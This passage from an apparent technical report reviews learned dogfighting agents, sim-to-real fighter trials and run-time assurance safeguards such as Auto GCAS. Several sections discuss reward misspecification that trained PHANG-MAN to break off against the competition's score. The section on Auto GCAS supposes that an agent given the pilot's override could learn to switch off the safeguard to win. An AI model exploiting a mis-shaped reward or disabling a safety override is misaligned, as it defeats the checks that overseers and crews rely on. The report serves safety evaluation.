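Pope and colleagues trace this to two training choices. They multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so fights would last long enough to produce useful experience of shooting and being shot at. This probably taught the agent that there would always be another exchange. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not tell when one more shot would win.

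Their reward formula suggests a third cause. At 800 feet, the simulator's damage rate is 0.88 per second, close to its maximum. But PHANG-MAN's reward for holding its aim fades out as the distance drops through 1,000 feet. At 800 feet it is only about 2% of its full value, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights is still at nearly full strength. If the code matched the formula in this respect, training rewarded PHANG-MAN for breaking off. The shaped reward conflicted with the competition's score over a range of a few hundred feet, and Heron's agent was winning in that range.

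Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Falco won the first four fights quickly with accurate gun attacks at the early merges. In the fifth, Banger turned away hard, at up to 9 g, and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic, because Heron's agents had hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, as Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, told Aviation Week. Heron had worked on that fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the deck and won.

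Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0. The organisers' article gives details only of Heron's match. Five fights are a very small sample for either agent.

### What the set-up left out

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek as saying the agent won consistently "in this limited environment". The environment's limits did not all favour the same side.

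The software had the advantage of perfect information. In The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, Falco's developers acknowledged that it received the opponent's coordinates and speed directly, while Banger had to look for the other aircraft through a low-resolution headset. Real flight trials have not fully removed this advantage. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, points out that the agent on the X-62A receives its opponent's data instead of sensing the opponent itself. Search estimates that fewer than 100 numbers describe the opponent's state, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits every second.

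The lack of g-forces helped the human pilot, Banger, who flew the 9 g turns of the last fight from a chair, without the physical strain they would cause in an aircraft. Banger could also change tactics between fights, while the rules prevented the agents from learning during the event.

The lack of training rules probably helped Falco. Javorsek said that both aircraft "routinely" broke the 500-foot separation rule and the limit on head-on shots. But Banger had spent a career obeying those rules, and told Aviation Week that the habit made it uncomfortable to take a head-on shot or fly where a collision was possible, which the agent could exploit. Falco's tactic might be legitimate in real combat, which has no such rules, but it would break them at almost every merge in practice fights, where any flight programme starts.

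There were no missiles, and the gun had no trigger. Bell said this meant Heron did not have to teach the agent when to fire, a decision for which useful training data are "really sparse".

### One network, a hierarchy or a set of rules

Falco and PHANG-MAN are learned agents built in different ways. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, attributes the company's victory in the trials to using reinforcement learning for everything, from the controls to the tactics. Rivals had used hand-written expert systems or hybrid hierarchies.

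Bell gives two further reasons for Falco's success. Falco trained for about five weeks, on at least 4 billion examples, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. It also changed its controls only about 10 times a second, which forced it to fly smoothly. In nose-to-nose passes, Bell said, Lockheed's agent kept losing its aim for fractions of a second, and Falco built up its lead in those moments.

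The two agents differed in architecture, control rate, reward and training opponents all at once, so the 16–4 score cannot show which difference mattered. PHANG-MAN's developers attribute the loss to their own training choices, not to the hierarchy. The final therefore doesn't prove that one large network fights better than several smaller ones.

The hierarchy is useful to someone judging a safety case because a flight log could show which policy had the controls at every tenth of a second. After a near miss, an investigator could tell whether the aggressive shooter or the control zone policy was flying. The log would not show why the policy gave a particular command, because each flying policy is a network with 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer.

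The hierarchy also creates its own hazard, because risky combinations of switches between policies can take the aircraft too low. Lockheed therefore gave the selector a separate penalty for low flying, even though it had trained all three policies to stay above the deck. Evidence that each part behaves safely does not establish that the whole agent is safe. This also holds when a team replaces one policy and keeps the rest.

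ALPHA, an earlier system, was much easier to inspect. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes it as a tree of small rule sets. Each set turns numbers into categories such as "far away" or "very threatening" and applies if-then rules to them. One rule might fire a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the expected accuracy is very high. In this "fuzzy" logic, a category can be partly true, so the output changes gradually as the situation does. EVE, a learning system also built from fuzzy rule sets, tuned ALPHA by repeatedly running many versions, scoring them and creating a new set of versions.

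Engineers can translate ALPHA's rules into formal logic and have a program check whether they satisfy a property under every starting condition. Nothing comparable is available for a network the size of PHANG-MAN's. But this kind of check covers only properties that someone has written down, and it tests the rules, not how the aircraft moves. The published results concern how well ALPHA fought.

Those results also come from a different kind of combat. ALPHA's missions took place entirely beyond visual range, in a simulator with noisy sensors. It controlled four aircraft against two with longer-range missiles and support from a radar plane. Its human opponent, Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and air battle manager, scored no kills and lost every time. Lee had helped develop ALPHA's tactics and is a co-author of the paper, so this was not an independent test. ALPHA shows that a tuned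 set of rules can manage missile tactics while remaining open to inspection. These missions did not test whether such rules could aim a gun as finely as Falco.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Realistic flight is now fairly easy to simulate, since anyone can download JSBSim. Models of weapons, sensors and opponents vary much more in realism, and a good flight model can hide their weaknesses.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses JSBSim models of the F-16 and the A-4, an older attack jet, in fights with several aircraft on each side. Its simulated gun reaches 3.5 kilometres, about 11,500 feet, across an angle of 8 degrees. A target in that zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step of a hundredth of a second, so only 4% of targets would survive two steps. In the 2020 trials, an attacker at 1,500 feet had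 to hold a much narrower cone on the target for 1.7 seconds. An agent trained with the 2025 paper's gun needs only to swing its nose roughly across an enemy, so its tactics might not work with a gun that needs more precise and sustained aim.

AeroJAX, a simulator that appears in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes the opposite compromise. It stages fights such as two against two. Whether an agent detects another aircraft depends partly on distance and partly on chance, and allies within radio range can share detections. The flight model includes drag and the loss of energy in turns but is simpler than JSBSim's, and the opponents follow hand-written rules. AeroJAX is used to compare learning algorithms, so a good result in it is weak evidence about any particular aircraft.

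Extra aircraft also make the separation claim harder to support. A duel has one pair of aircraft to keep apart, while a two-against-two fight has six, including one pair of allies on each side. An agent's reward and run-time assurance must therefore cover allies as well as enemies.

Recent work also lets the agent decide when to fire. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), Jung, Son and colleagues trained an agent to fly a JSBSim F-16 with a gun, five missiles and five countermeasures. Ten times a second, the agent sets the flight controls and chooses to fire a missile, fire the gun, release a countermeasure or do none of these. Firing a missile restricts how the agent can turn, because the missile works only if the agent keeps the target locked after launch.

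In Jung and colleagues' method, one part of the policy first picks the weapon action. The software then combines that choice with a summary of the last few moments of flight and finds the closest match in a learned list of tactical patterns, which guides the part of the policy that moves the controls. Against the hardest opponent, an armed learned agent met at an immediate merge, the agent succeeded in 76.8% of fights, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method. It was trained and evaluated against the same fixed opponents, so its success rate does not show how it would do against new ones.

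The reward in that study is positive for destroying the opponent and includes a small penalty for each missile fired, to discourage waste. It has no term for whether the target is legitimate, and doesn't need one in a simulator where the only other aircraft is the enemy. A real programme could not rely on this training for the decision to fire.

The design separates the decision to fire from the flying, so engineers could in principle let a person make that decision. But the agent learned to fly with its own decisions taking effect at once. If a person took two seconds to approve a shot, the agent could end up in positions it rarely met in training, so a programme that added an approval step would have to train and test the agent with that delay.

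Some tasks may not need reinforcement learning. Search built Tunnel, a small training environment with realistic, non-linear F-16 dynamics, and had agents fly down a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. Agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the end only some of the time, while a simple hand-written controller and an agent trained to copy an existing autopilot both did so reliably. The study took a week and used far fewer than the billions of examples used to train Falco, so it does not show that reinforcement learning cannot fly a corridor. It does support Search's advice to choose the simplest method that does the job reliably. In a dogfighting system, that might mean using a conventional autopilot for transit flights and the return to the test range, which would also reduce the amount of learned behaviour the safety case has to cover.

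*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) presents a method for explaining a trained agent's choices. It replaces the agent's chosen action with each of the alternatives, averages the reward over 1,000 simulated episodes and displays the results as a heatmap. The heatmap shows, for example, that "Decelerate" tends to earn less than other actions. This can help a developer find out why an agent favours a manoeuvre, but the average can hide the one merge in which the usual choice is disastrous. The method also explains choices only in terms of what the reward measures. Applied to one of PHANG-MAN's shooters, it might well show that pressing on head-on earned more than turning away. That would be a correct account of the training, but a reviewer could not use it as evidence of safe separation, because the shooters' reward had no term for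 separation.

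## From simulator to aircraft: the flight trials

PHANG-MAN and Falco fought their human opponents only in simulation. Before a learned agent can fly a real fighter, its developers have to deal with the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator the agent trained in and the aircraft and sensors it will use. Almost all the evidence about a policy comes from simulation, and that evidence supports a claim about an aircraft only as far as the simulator resembles that aircraft.

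### What changes outside the simulator

A flight simulator calculates the forces on an aircraft from a model whose parameters engineers take from measurements. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) built such a model for a small drone that learned to intercept other drones. They flew it three times with a vane on the fuselage to record its angle of attack, then fitted the aerodynamic parameters to the data. To estimate how strongly the drone resists rotation, they treated the fuselage as a box and the wing as a flat plate. Models of the F-16 rest on far more data, but they are still approximations. A real F-16 also burns fuel, carries different loads and flies through gusts.

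Small errors in the simulator's model of the aircraft can matter in a turning fight. If the real aircraft turns 2% more slowly than the simulated one, it will be about 7 degrees behind after a full circle, and the gun cone in the 2020 trials was only 2 degrees wide. The policy receives the aircraft's actual position and attitude at every step, so it can correct its aim. But it cannot make the aircraft turn faster, so a plan that depended on pointing the nose at the opponent first may fail.

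Delay is a separate problem. A simulator can give the policy the current state of the fight, but real measurements take time to collect, process and send. If an aircraft turning at 20 degrees per second uses a measurement of its opponent's direction that is a tenth of a second old, and does not allow for the delay, its aim is off by 2 degrees. In the same time, two fighters meeting head-on at 450 knots each close about 150 feet.

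Sensors make mistakes as well. The interceptor drone finds its target with a single camera, and software draws a box around anything it takes for a drone. For training, van Hamersveld and colleagues simulated how often the software would spot a target d metres away:

P(detection) = 0.05 + 0.95 e^(−d/150)

This gives 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 metres and 18% at 300 metres. Real detectors tend to miss many frames in a row, so the simulated misses also came in runs. Sometimes the simulated box was wrong for about a second, as happens when the software boxes the fuselage and leaves out the wings. The drone estimates distance from the target's apparent width, so this error makes the target seem further away than it is.

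The policy did not learn to intercept when it trained on the raw boxes, but it did when it trained on the output of a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target will move. The team used the same filter, with the same settings, in training and in flight, which removed one possible difference between the two. The drone then intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flights. The team compared the policy with conventional guidance only in simulation, where the policy did better under most conditions, so the flights do not show that it is better in the air.

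PHANG-MAN trained without any of these errors. An agent like it would need either retraining or an aircraft that supplies nearly perfect information about the opponent.

### When rounding decides a fight

PHANG-MAN never left the simulator, but Pope and colleagues at Lockheed still ran into a hardware problem. When they ran the same networks, with the same inputs and in identical software containers, on different types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. At fifty commands a second, the differences compounded until the simulated F-16 drifted off its original course, and sometimes a win became a loss or vice versa.

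They suspected that the processors round numbers differently but did not confirm it. The explanation is plausible because a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A network as large as PHANG-MAN's adds a great many numbers.

They trained all the policies with the inputs cut to six decimal places and the commands cut to two, to discard the digits that differed between processors. A command of 0.4371234 on one processor and 0.4371244 on the other then becomes 0.43 on both.

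This makes disagreements much rarer but cannot rule them out. If the two processors compute 0.4299995 and 0.4300005, the shortened commands are 0.42 and 0.43, so a difference of a millionth becomes a hundredth. If commands were spread evenly over their range, this would happen to about one value in 10,000. PHANG-MAN sends four values 50 times a second, or 60,000 in a fight that lasts the full 300 seconds. Such a fight would have about six disagreements, while a 20-second fight would usually have none.

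In the air, gusts and sensor errors are far larger than a millionth, so rounding adds little to the danger. But if such a tiny change can reverse the result of a fight, one win is weak evidence that an agent is better than its opponent. When engineers write a claim about "Version 7 of the agent", they should also specify the processor as well as the software, because test results from one type of processor may not hold on another.

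### Training in many simulators at once

Developers often try to narrow the gap with domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's settings from one training fight to the next, so that the policy cannot come to depend on a single version of the physics. The objective becomes an average over these settings:

maximise over π: E_ξ [ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ξ ] ]

Here ξ is one set of values for quantities such as drag, engine response, sensor error and delay. If the delay can range from zero to a fifth of a second, a policy that works only with instant information will score poorly on average. Designers hope that the real aircraft will behave like one of the many simulated ones. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied the detector's bias, missed detections and delay as their drone's training progressed.

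This usually reduces the policy's performance. If its inputs don't show whether the aircraft needs 3,000 feet or 3,300 feet to turn, the policy has to leave room for the wider turn.

Randomisation also covers only what the simulator includes. The drone's simulator has no realistic model of flight after a stall, when the wings have lost much of their lift. Instead, the developers penalised high angles of attack and ended a training run if the drone stalled. This is a sensible way to avoid stalls, but the policy never practised recovering from one, and no choice of ξ would have given it that practice. Similarly, the simulated targets were points that moved or accelerated, with no wings or engine to limit their turns.

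The average score can also hide danger. A policy that fights very well under 99 settings and crashes under the hundredth may score higher than a cautious policy that survives all 100. A reviewer therefore needs to see the worst results as well as the average, and the reasons for each range of settings. If nobody measured the delay on the real aircraft, the safety case should record the range of delays used in training as an assumption.

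### The X-62A

Most of the American trials used the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a heavily modified two-seat F-16D that has served for decades as a flying simulator. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and an upgrade completed in 2022 allowed learned agents to fly it.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. They could also fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official said the aircraft's safety trip system made such quick changes possible without raising new airworthiness problems.

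This arrangement suits an agent that nobody can fully verify. If the safety case rests on the trip system and the safety pilot, engineers can replace the agent without redoing the whole case, provided those safeguards stay the same and can cope with whatever the new agent does. The X-62A has since carried other safeguards. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre and was tested with a human pilot at the controls.

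The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, and in the first agent flights it imitated an F-16. If its handling matched the simulator more closely than an ordinary F-16's would, those flights would understate the gap between simulator and aircraft that an agent would face in other aircraft. A standard fighter provides a better test, but none flew under an agent's control in the American programme until 2026.

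### Air Combat Evolution

The table lists the main publicly described trials of full-size aircraft since 2022 and the kind of combat in each.

| Date | Aircraft and software | Combat | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A, ACE agents | WVR | Dogfights against simulated opponents |
| December 2022 | X-62A, AFRL agents | BVR | One-on-one fights against a simulated opponent |
| September 2023 | X-62A, ACE agents | WVR | Dogfights against a crewed F-16 |
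| May and June 2025 | Gripen E, Helsing's Centaur | BVR | Engagements, including against a crewed Gripen D |
| Announced February 2026 | X-62A, Lockheed Martin agent | Not stated | Evading a missile |
| April 2026 | X-62A, HAVE HEAT agent | Not stated | Intercepting a T-38 jet |
| Announced July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | None described | Controlling the aircraft |
| October 2026 | Two FQ-44As, Hivemind | BVR | Formation flight and air combat tactics |
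| Announced November 2026 | Gripen E, Saab's own agent | BVR | Combat scenarios |

The 2022 flights took place from 1 to 16 December at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AFRL counts 12 flights, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for combat beyond visual range. Both programmes' agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring against simulated opponents.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory as developers of the dogfighting agents. The programme originally planned to fly smaller aircraft first. Using the X-62A let it skip that stage, which saved a year or more but also removed a chance to find problems on cheaper, uncrewed aircraft.

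ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler. The flights therefore tested a series of different systems and cannot count as 21 trials of one finished agent. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, says engineers uploaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off. In the air, the crew switched between versions of the same agent from one practice fight to the next.

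The number of changed lines is hard to interpret. Retraining a neural network can greatly change how it behaves without altering a line of code, while a large change to a data recorder's code might not affect the flying. For a safety case, it matters more whether any of the 100,000 lines belonged to the trip system. If they did, the team changed the safeguard as well as the agent, and would need fresh evidence for both.

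The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023. The team began with the agent defending, then let it attack, and finally had the two aircraft approach nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined closing speed. At that speed, they would have collided about 1.1 seconds later if neither had turned.

A separation of 2,000 feet is four times the Navy's 500-foot training minimum, which was a reasonable margin for a first test. However, the flights provide no direct evidence of how the agents behave close to that minimum. They also did not repeat the head-on gun attacks that won the 2020 final. Under that competition's scoring rule, a perfectly aimed pass at 1,200 miles per hour would remove only about 11% of an opponent's health between 3,000 and 2,000 feet. Continuing to 500 feet would raise the total to 71%.

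The programme addressed a weakness in PHANG-MAN's training, which had no penalty for a nose-to-nose near miss. A Department of Defense update in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* describes new methods to train and test agents for compliance with safety requirements. The agents had to avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft, stay within the aircraft's flight limits, follow combat training rules and keep a clear line of fire. The update gives no compliance rates, so it doesn't show how well the agents met these requirements.

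The safety pilots never used the cut-off switch in these dogfights, but this does not show that no intervention was needed. The X-62A also has automatic safeguards, and its trip system could have intervened before the pilots needed to. Kohler does not report the number of automatic interventions.

Defense One reports that officials withheld the win-loss record for "national security reasons". Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 after a DARPA briefing that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test." He did not make clear whether he meant simulated or real fights, and the way a test is structured can decide who wins.

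Kendall also said that software responds in a microsecond and the best pilots in a few tenths of a second. That ratio, more than 100,000 to one, exaggerates the difference. Falco changed its controls about ten times a second, so it could take up to a tenth of a second to begin responding to a new development, and an aircraft then needs time to move. The agent would still usually react sooner than a pilot.

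On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis) reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls as agents responded to a simulated threat. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the aircraft pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Both accounts could be true if, for example, a real aircraft stood in for the threat during part of the flight. The difference matters for safety because a simulated opponent cannot collide with the X-62A.

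### What officials have said about the gap

After the first flights, Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the team had no major issues but had found "some differences" from the simulation. He again mentioned gaps between simulated and real tests after the 2023 dogfights, and Valpiani said the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team had not expected. None of these statements specifies a manoeuvre, a measurement or the size of a difference, so the public cannot tell whether the differences were slight or dangerous.

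Engineers can use three comparisons to separate the causes of the gap between simulation and flight. First, they can feed the commands recorded in flight into the simulator and check whether the simulated aircraft follows the same path. Any difference comes from the model of the aircraft or from conditions such as wind. Second, they can feed the recorded inputs into the policy on the ground and check whether it gives the same commands. A mismatch would reveal a problem with the hardware or software. Third, they can rerun the whole fight in simulation from the same starting point.

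The third comparison looks the most realistic but is the hardest to interpret. A tiny difference can make two runs diverge, as PHANG-MAN's rounding problem showed, so one fight that ends differently does not prove that the simulator is poor. Engineers would have to compare many fights to check whether the simulator predicts the right spread of outcomes, particularly how often the aircraft come too close.

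Lockheed Martin has made a stronger claim, reported by The Aviationist in February 2026, that flights of its missile-evasion agent demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Students at the Test Pilot School designed the scenario, and the agent trained on billions of simulated missions. The students then tried it in an F-16 simulator and flew it on the X-62A at more than 100 test points. The company also matched its simulation to the behaviour seen in flight, which let engineers correct the agent and return it to the aircraft within hours.

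A test point can be as small as one manoeuvre from one starting condition, so 100 test points are not the same as 100 complete missions. The claim also lacks an evasion rate or a figure for how closely the flights matched the simulation. The new algorithms that the students assessed are more useful for a safety case, because they monitor whether an agent in flight is reproducing its simulated performance. If such a monitor worked reliably, it could warn a crew that the agent had moved outside the conditions covered by its training evidence. The monitor would need its own tests, including cases in which the agent had really gone wrong.

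### Live sensors and ordinary aircraft

Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The agent used live tracking data from the X-62A's infrared pod. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, according to Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules to keep an agent within its operating limits.

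Using the pod to track the target addresses part of Search's criticism that agents on the X-62A received their opponent's data instead of sensing it for themselves, although the agent still relied on the pod to do the tracking. An intercept requires an aircraft to reach a useful position relative to its target, but not to beat a target that is trying to get behind it. Neither Ryan nor Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports how hard the T-38 manoeuvred or whether the intercepts began within visual range.

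Infrared sensors are also limited because they measure the direction of a heat source well but do not measure its distance directly. The system has to estimate distance in some other way, much as the small drone does with its camera. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A, which would supply distance. In a dogfight, the opponent can also leave the field of view of a forward-looking sensor, whereas a human pilot can look back over a shoulder.

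The trials then moved to standard fighters. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying an F-16 in VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint programme with the Air Force. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and agent control. The VENOM kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without altering the aircraft's core software, so much of the existing evidence about that software should still apply. Engineers still need evidence about the new connection, including what happens if it fails during a hard turn.

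*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first flights came two years after work on the aircraft began. DARPA's announcement concerns control of the aircraft and does not describe any combat. The flights are still an important step, because with several converted F-16s, testers can check whether an agent that works on one aircraft also works on the next. They could not do this with the X-62A because there is only one.

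The VENOM aircraft will serve a new DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR focuses on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, so good results in it would not show how an agent behaves at the merge. Valpiani, who moved to DARPA to run the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in the confusion of war.

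### Gripen and the uncrewed jets

Sweden began its flight trials with combat beyond visual range. On 28 May 2025, a Gripen E fighter flew for the first time with Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. Saab, which makes the Gripen, says that the trial used sensor data to track the target and varied the starting distances and speeds (Saab, 2025). The team also switched off data from the command system to see whether Centaur could manage without it. This is a good test because an agent may have learned to depend on that data.

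Accounts differ on Centaur's role in the decision to fire. In TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, Centaur gives the pilot cues to fire simulated weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands". Unlike a cue, a command might not leave the decision to a person. A safety pilot was aboard and could take control, but that alone does not establish who would have authorised a real shot.

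The companies called the trials a success but gave no score when they announced them. Business Standard quoted Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a former fighter pilot, as saying it was "not a given who will win". Wandt added that some pilots still had a chance but that this would change fast. His first remark suggests that the agent was competitive, but his second is a forecast from a company with an interest in selling the technology.

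In November 2026, Saab revealed that it had also flown its own agents. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that one controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range after training in simulation. The trials had been running for about two years and included tasks such as assessing battle damage, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026).

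Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that the only hold-up was how quickly the Swedish authorities could absorb them. But the authorities also have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the developer cannot make that decision for them. The Gripen keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so a fault in the agent is less likely to spread to the flight controls. However, a working flight-control system could still carry out a dangerous command from the agent.

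Saab also says that a new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older computers took to run it 1,200 times. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying. This could expose rare failures that fewer runs would miss, but not failures that depend on something missing from the simulator, because it would be missing from every run.

The trials of the FQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by the American company Anduril, differ most from the X-62A's conditions. Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, first flew on a single FQ-44A over the Mojave Desert (Shield AI, *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft*, 2026). On 26 October 2026, two of the jets flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range.

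*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) describes how an operator on the ground gave general instructions and the aircraft worked out the coordinated manoeuvres. The tactics were for combat beyond visual range, as *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) confirms, although the Greek headline calls them dogfighting manoeuvres. The flight is not necessarily evidence about reinforcement learning, because "autonomy software" can include hand-written rules as well as learned policies.

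The FQ-44A has nobody aboard, so a hard turn cannot make a safety pilot black out. But every part of a safety case that relied on that pilot to notice a problem and take over must now rely on something else. An operator on the ground sees the aircraft through a data link, which adds delay and can fail. The X-62A's record with a pilot in the cockpit therefore cannot support the FQ-44A's safety case without a new argument about supervision.

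All of these trials were American or Swedish, but we can't infer the state of Chinese work from that. To compare a Chinese trial with these, we would need to know whether the aircraft was a full-size fighter or a small drone, whether the opponent was real and fought back, and whether the agent sensed its opponent or received its coordinates. A headline about a machine beating a pilot can be accurate without including any of these details.

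### What a reviewer can take from the record

The flights show that agents trained in simulation can control full-size fighters, and that a test team can let them manoeuvre against a crewed aircraft when independent safeguards and a safety pilot are in place. Almost all the public evidence on dogfighting comes from one aircraft, the X-62A, and the only trials in the table with an agent flying against a crewed opponent within visual range took place in September 2023. Flights beyond visual range add evidence that agents can work with real sensors and on other aircraft, but very little about separation at the merge, because the aircraft may never get that close.

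Much less is public about the agents' fighting skill. Outsiders do not know how many dogfights the agents flew in September 2023, how many they won, which versions took part or what the F-16 pilots were free to try. Secrecy about the score is understandable, since the score would help an enemy judge the agents. A reviewer inside the programme can presumably see it. For anyone outside, the agents' skill in real dogfights is unknown, and the 5–0 result from 2020 is not a substitute for the missing results.

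The missing information on flight safety is more basic, and some of it might be publishable without revealing tactics. It includes the number of automatic interventions, the closest approach in each fight compared with the simulator's prediction, and the software and hardware versions on each flight. A reviewer could use this information to judge whether the agents flew safely themselves or the safeguards kept them safe. Without it, a reader can conclude at most that the agents, safeguards and pilots together worked on the days they flew.

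## Limiting what the agent can do in flight

Nobody can check a trained policy in every situation it might meet. Run time assurance avoids this problem for flight safety by placing a much simpler system between the policy and the flight controls. This system has a narrow job, such as keeping the aircraft above a certain height, and only one or two ways of doing it, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly. It passes on the policy's commands while they are safe and changes or replaces them when they are not.

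### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Such a system has been in service longest on aircraft with human pilots. US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does this only at the last instant and needs no help from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious. The pilot can override it.

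Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and currently credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli branch, gave the same numbers when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably older. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on two of its jets.

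Counting saves takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, though Lockheed Martin counts only one of them. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered without further help. In the other, a pilot practising dogfighting in 2021 lost sight of the other aircraft and, while looking for it, flew into a dive towards the Pacific at about 800 miles per hour. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. A programme that flies a learned agent will have similar arguments about what its safeguards did, so it should define what counts as an intervention before the first flight.

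During development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That many successes in a row would be unlikely if one pull-up in 500 failed. Engineers could collect this evidence because the system always flies the same manoeuvre.

They can also calculate how much height the manoeuvre needs. For an aircraft with its wings level, at constant speed v and a load of n times gravity, the equations of motion give:

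height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)]

Here θ is the angle of the dive when the pull begins. At 450 knots and 50 degrees nose-down, an aircraft loses about 1,530 feet in a 5 g pull. It loses another 580 feet if it first takes a second to roll level and build up the load, so the recovery takes about 2,100 feet. To keep the aircraft above a 5,000-foot limit in such a dive, an override would have to act at about 7,100 feet. If another rule capped the load at 4 g to protect the safety pilot, the override would have to act almost 500 feet higher. Engineers therefore can't choose the height limit and the load limit separately.

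Pilots seldom need such a system, with only twelve saves across hundreds of F-16s in about twelve years, but a learned agent that fights close to the height limit might trigger it several times in one flight. The agent should also have no access to the pilot's override, because it could learn to switch off the safeguard if doing so helped it win in training.

### Switching and filtering

Auto GCAS is a switching design, which replaces the pilot's commands with a fixed manoeuvre and then returns control. Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched designs, which keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition. Latching prevents control from switching rapidly between the agent and the override.

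The X-62A's safety trips are a second switching layer around whatever run time assurance a team is testing. They turn off the whole experimental system, including that run time assurance, and restore the aircraft's normal handling. They also confine experiments to part of the F-16's flight envelope, so the safety pilot has room to recover.

Switching is easy to analyse but disruptive. It takes all control away from an agent that drifts towards the edge of the test range, even if a slightly tighter turn would have kept the aircraft inside. A filtering design is meant to make only the smallest change to the agent's commands that keeps the aircraft safe.

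Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive inside a limit and zero at the limit, such as the distance to an airspace boundary. The filter restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k h

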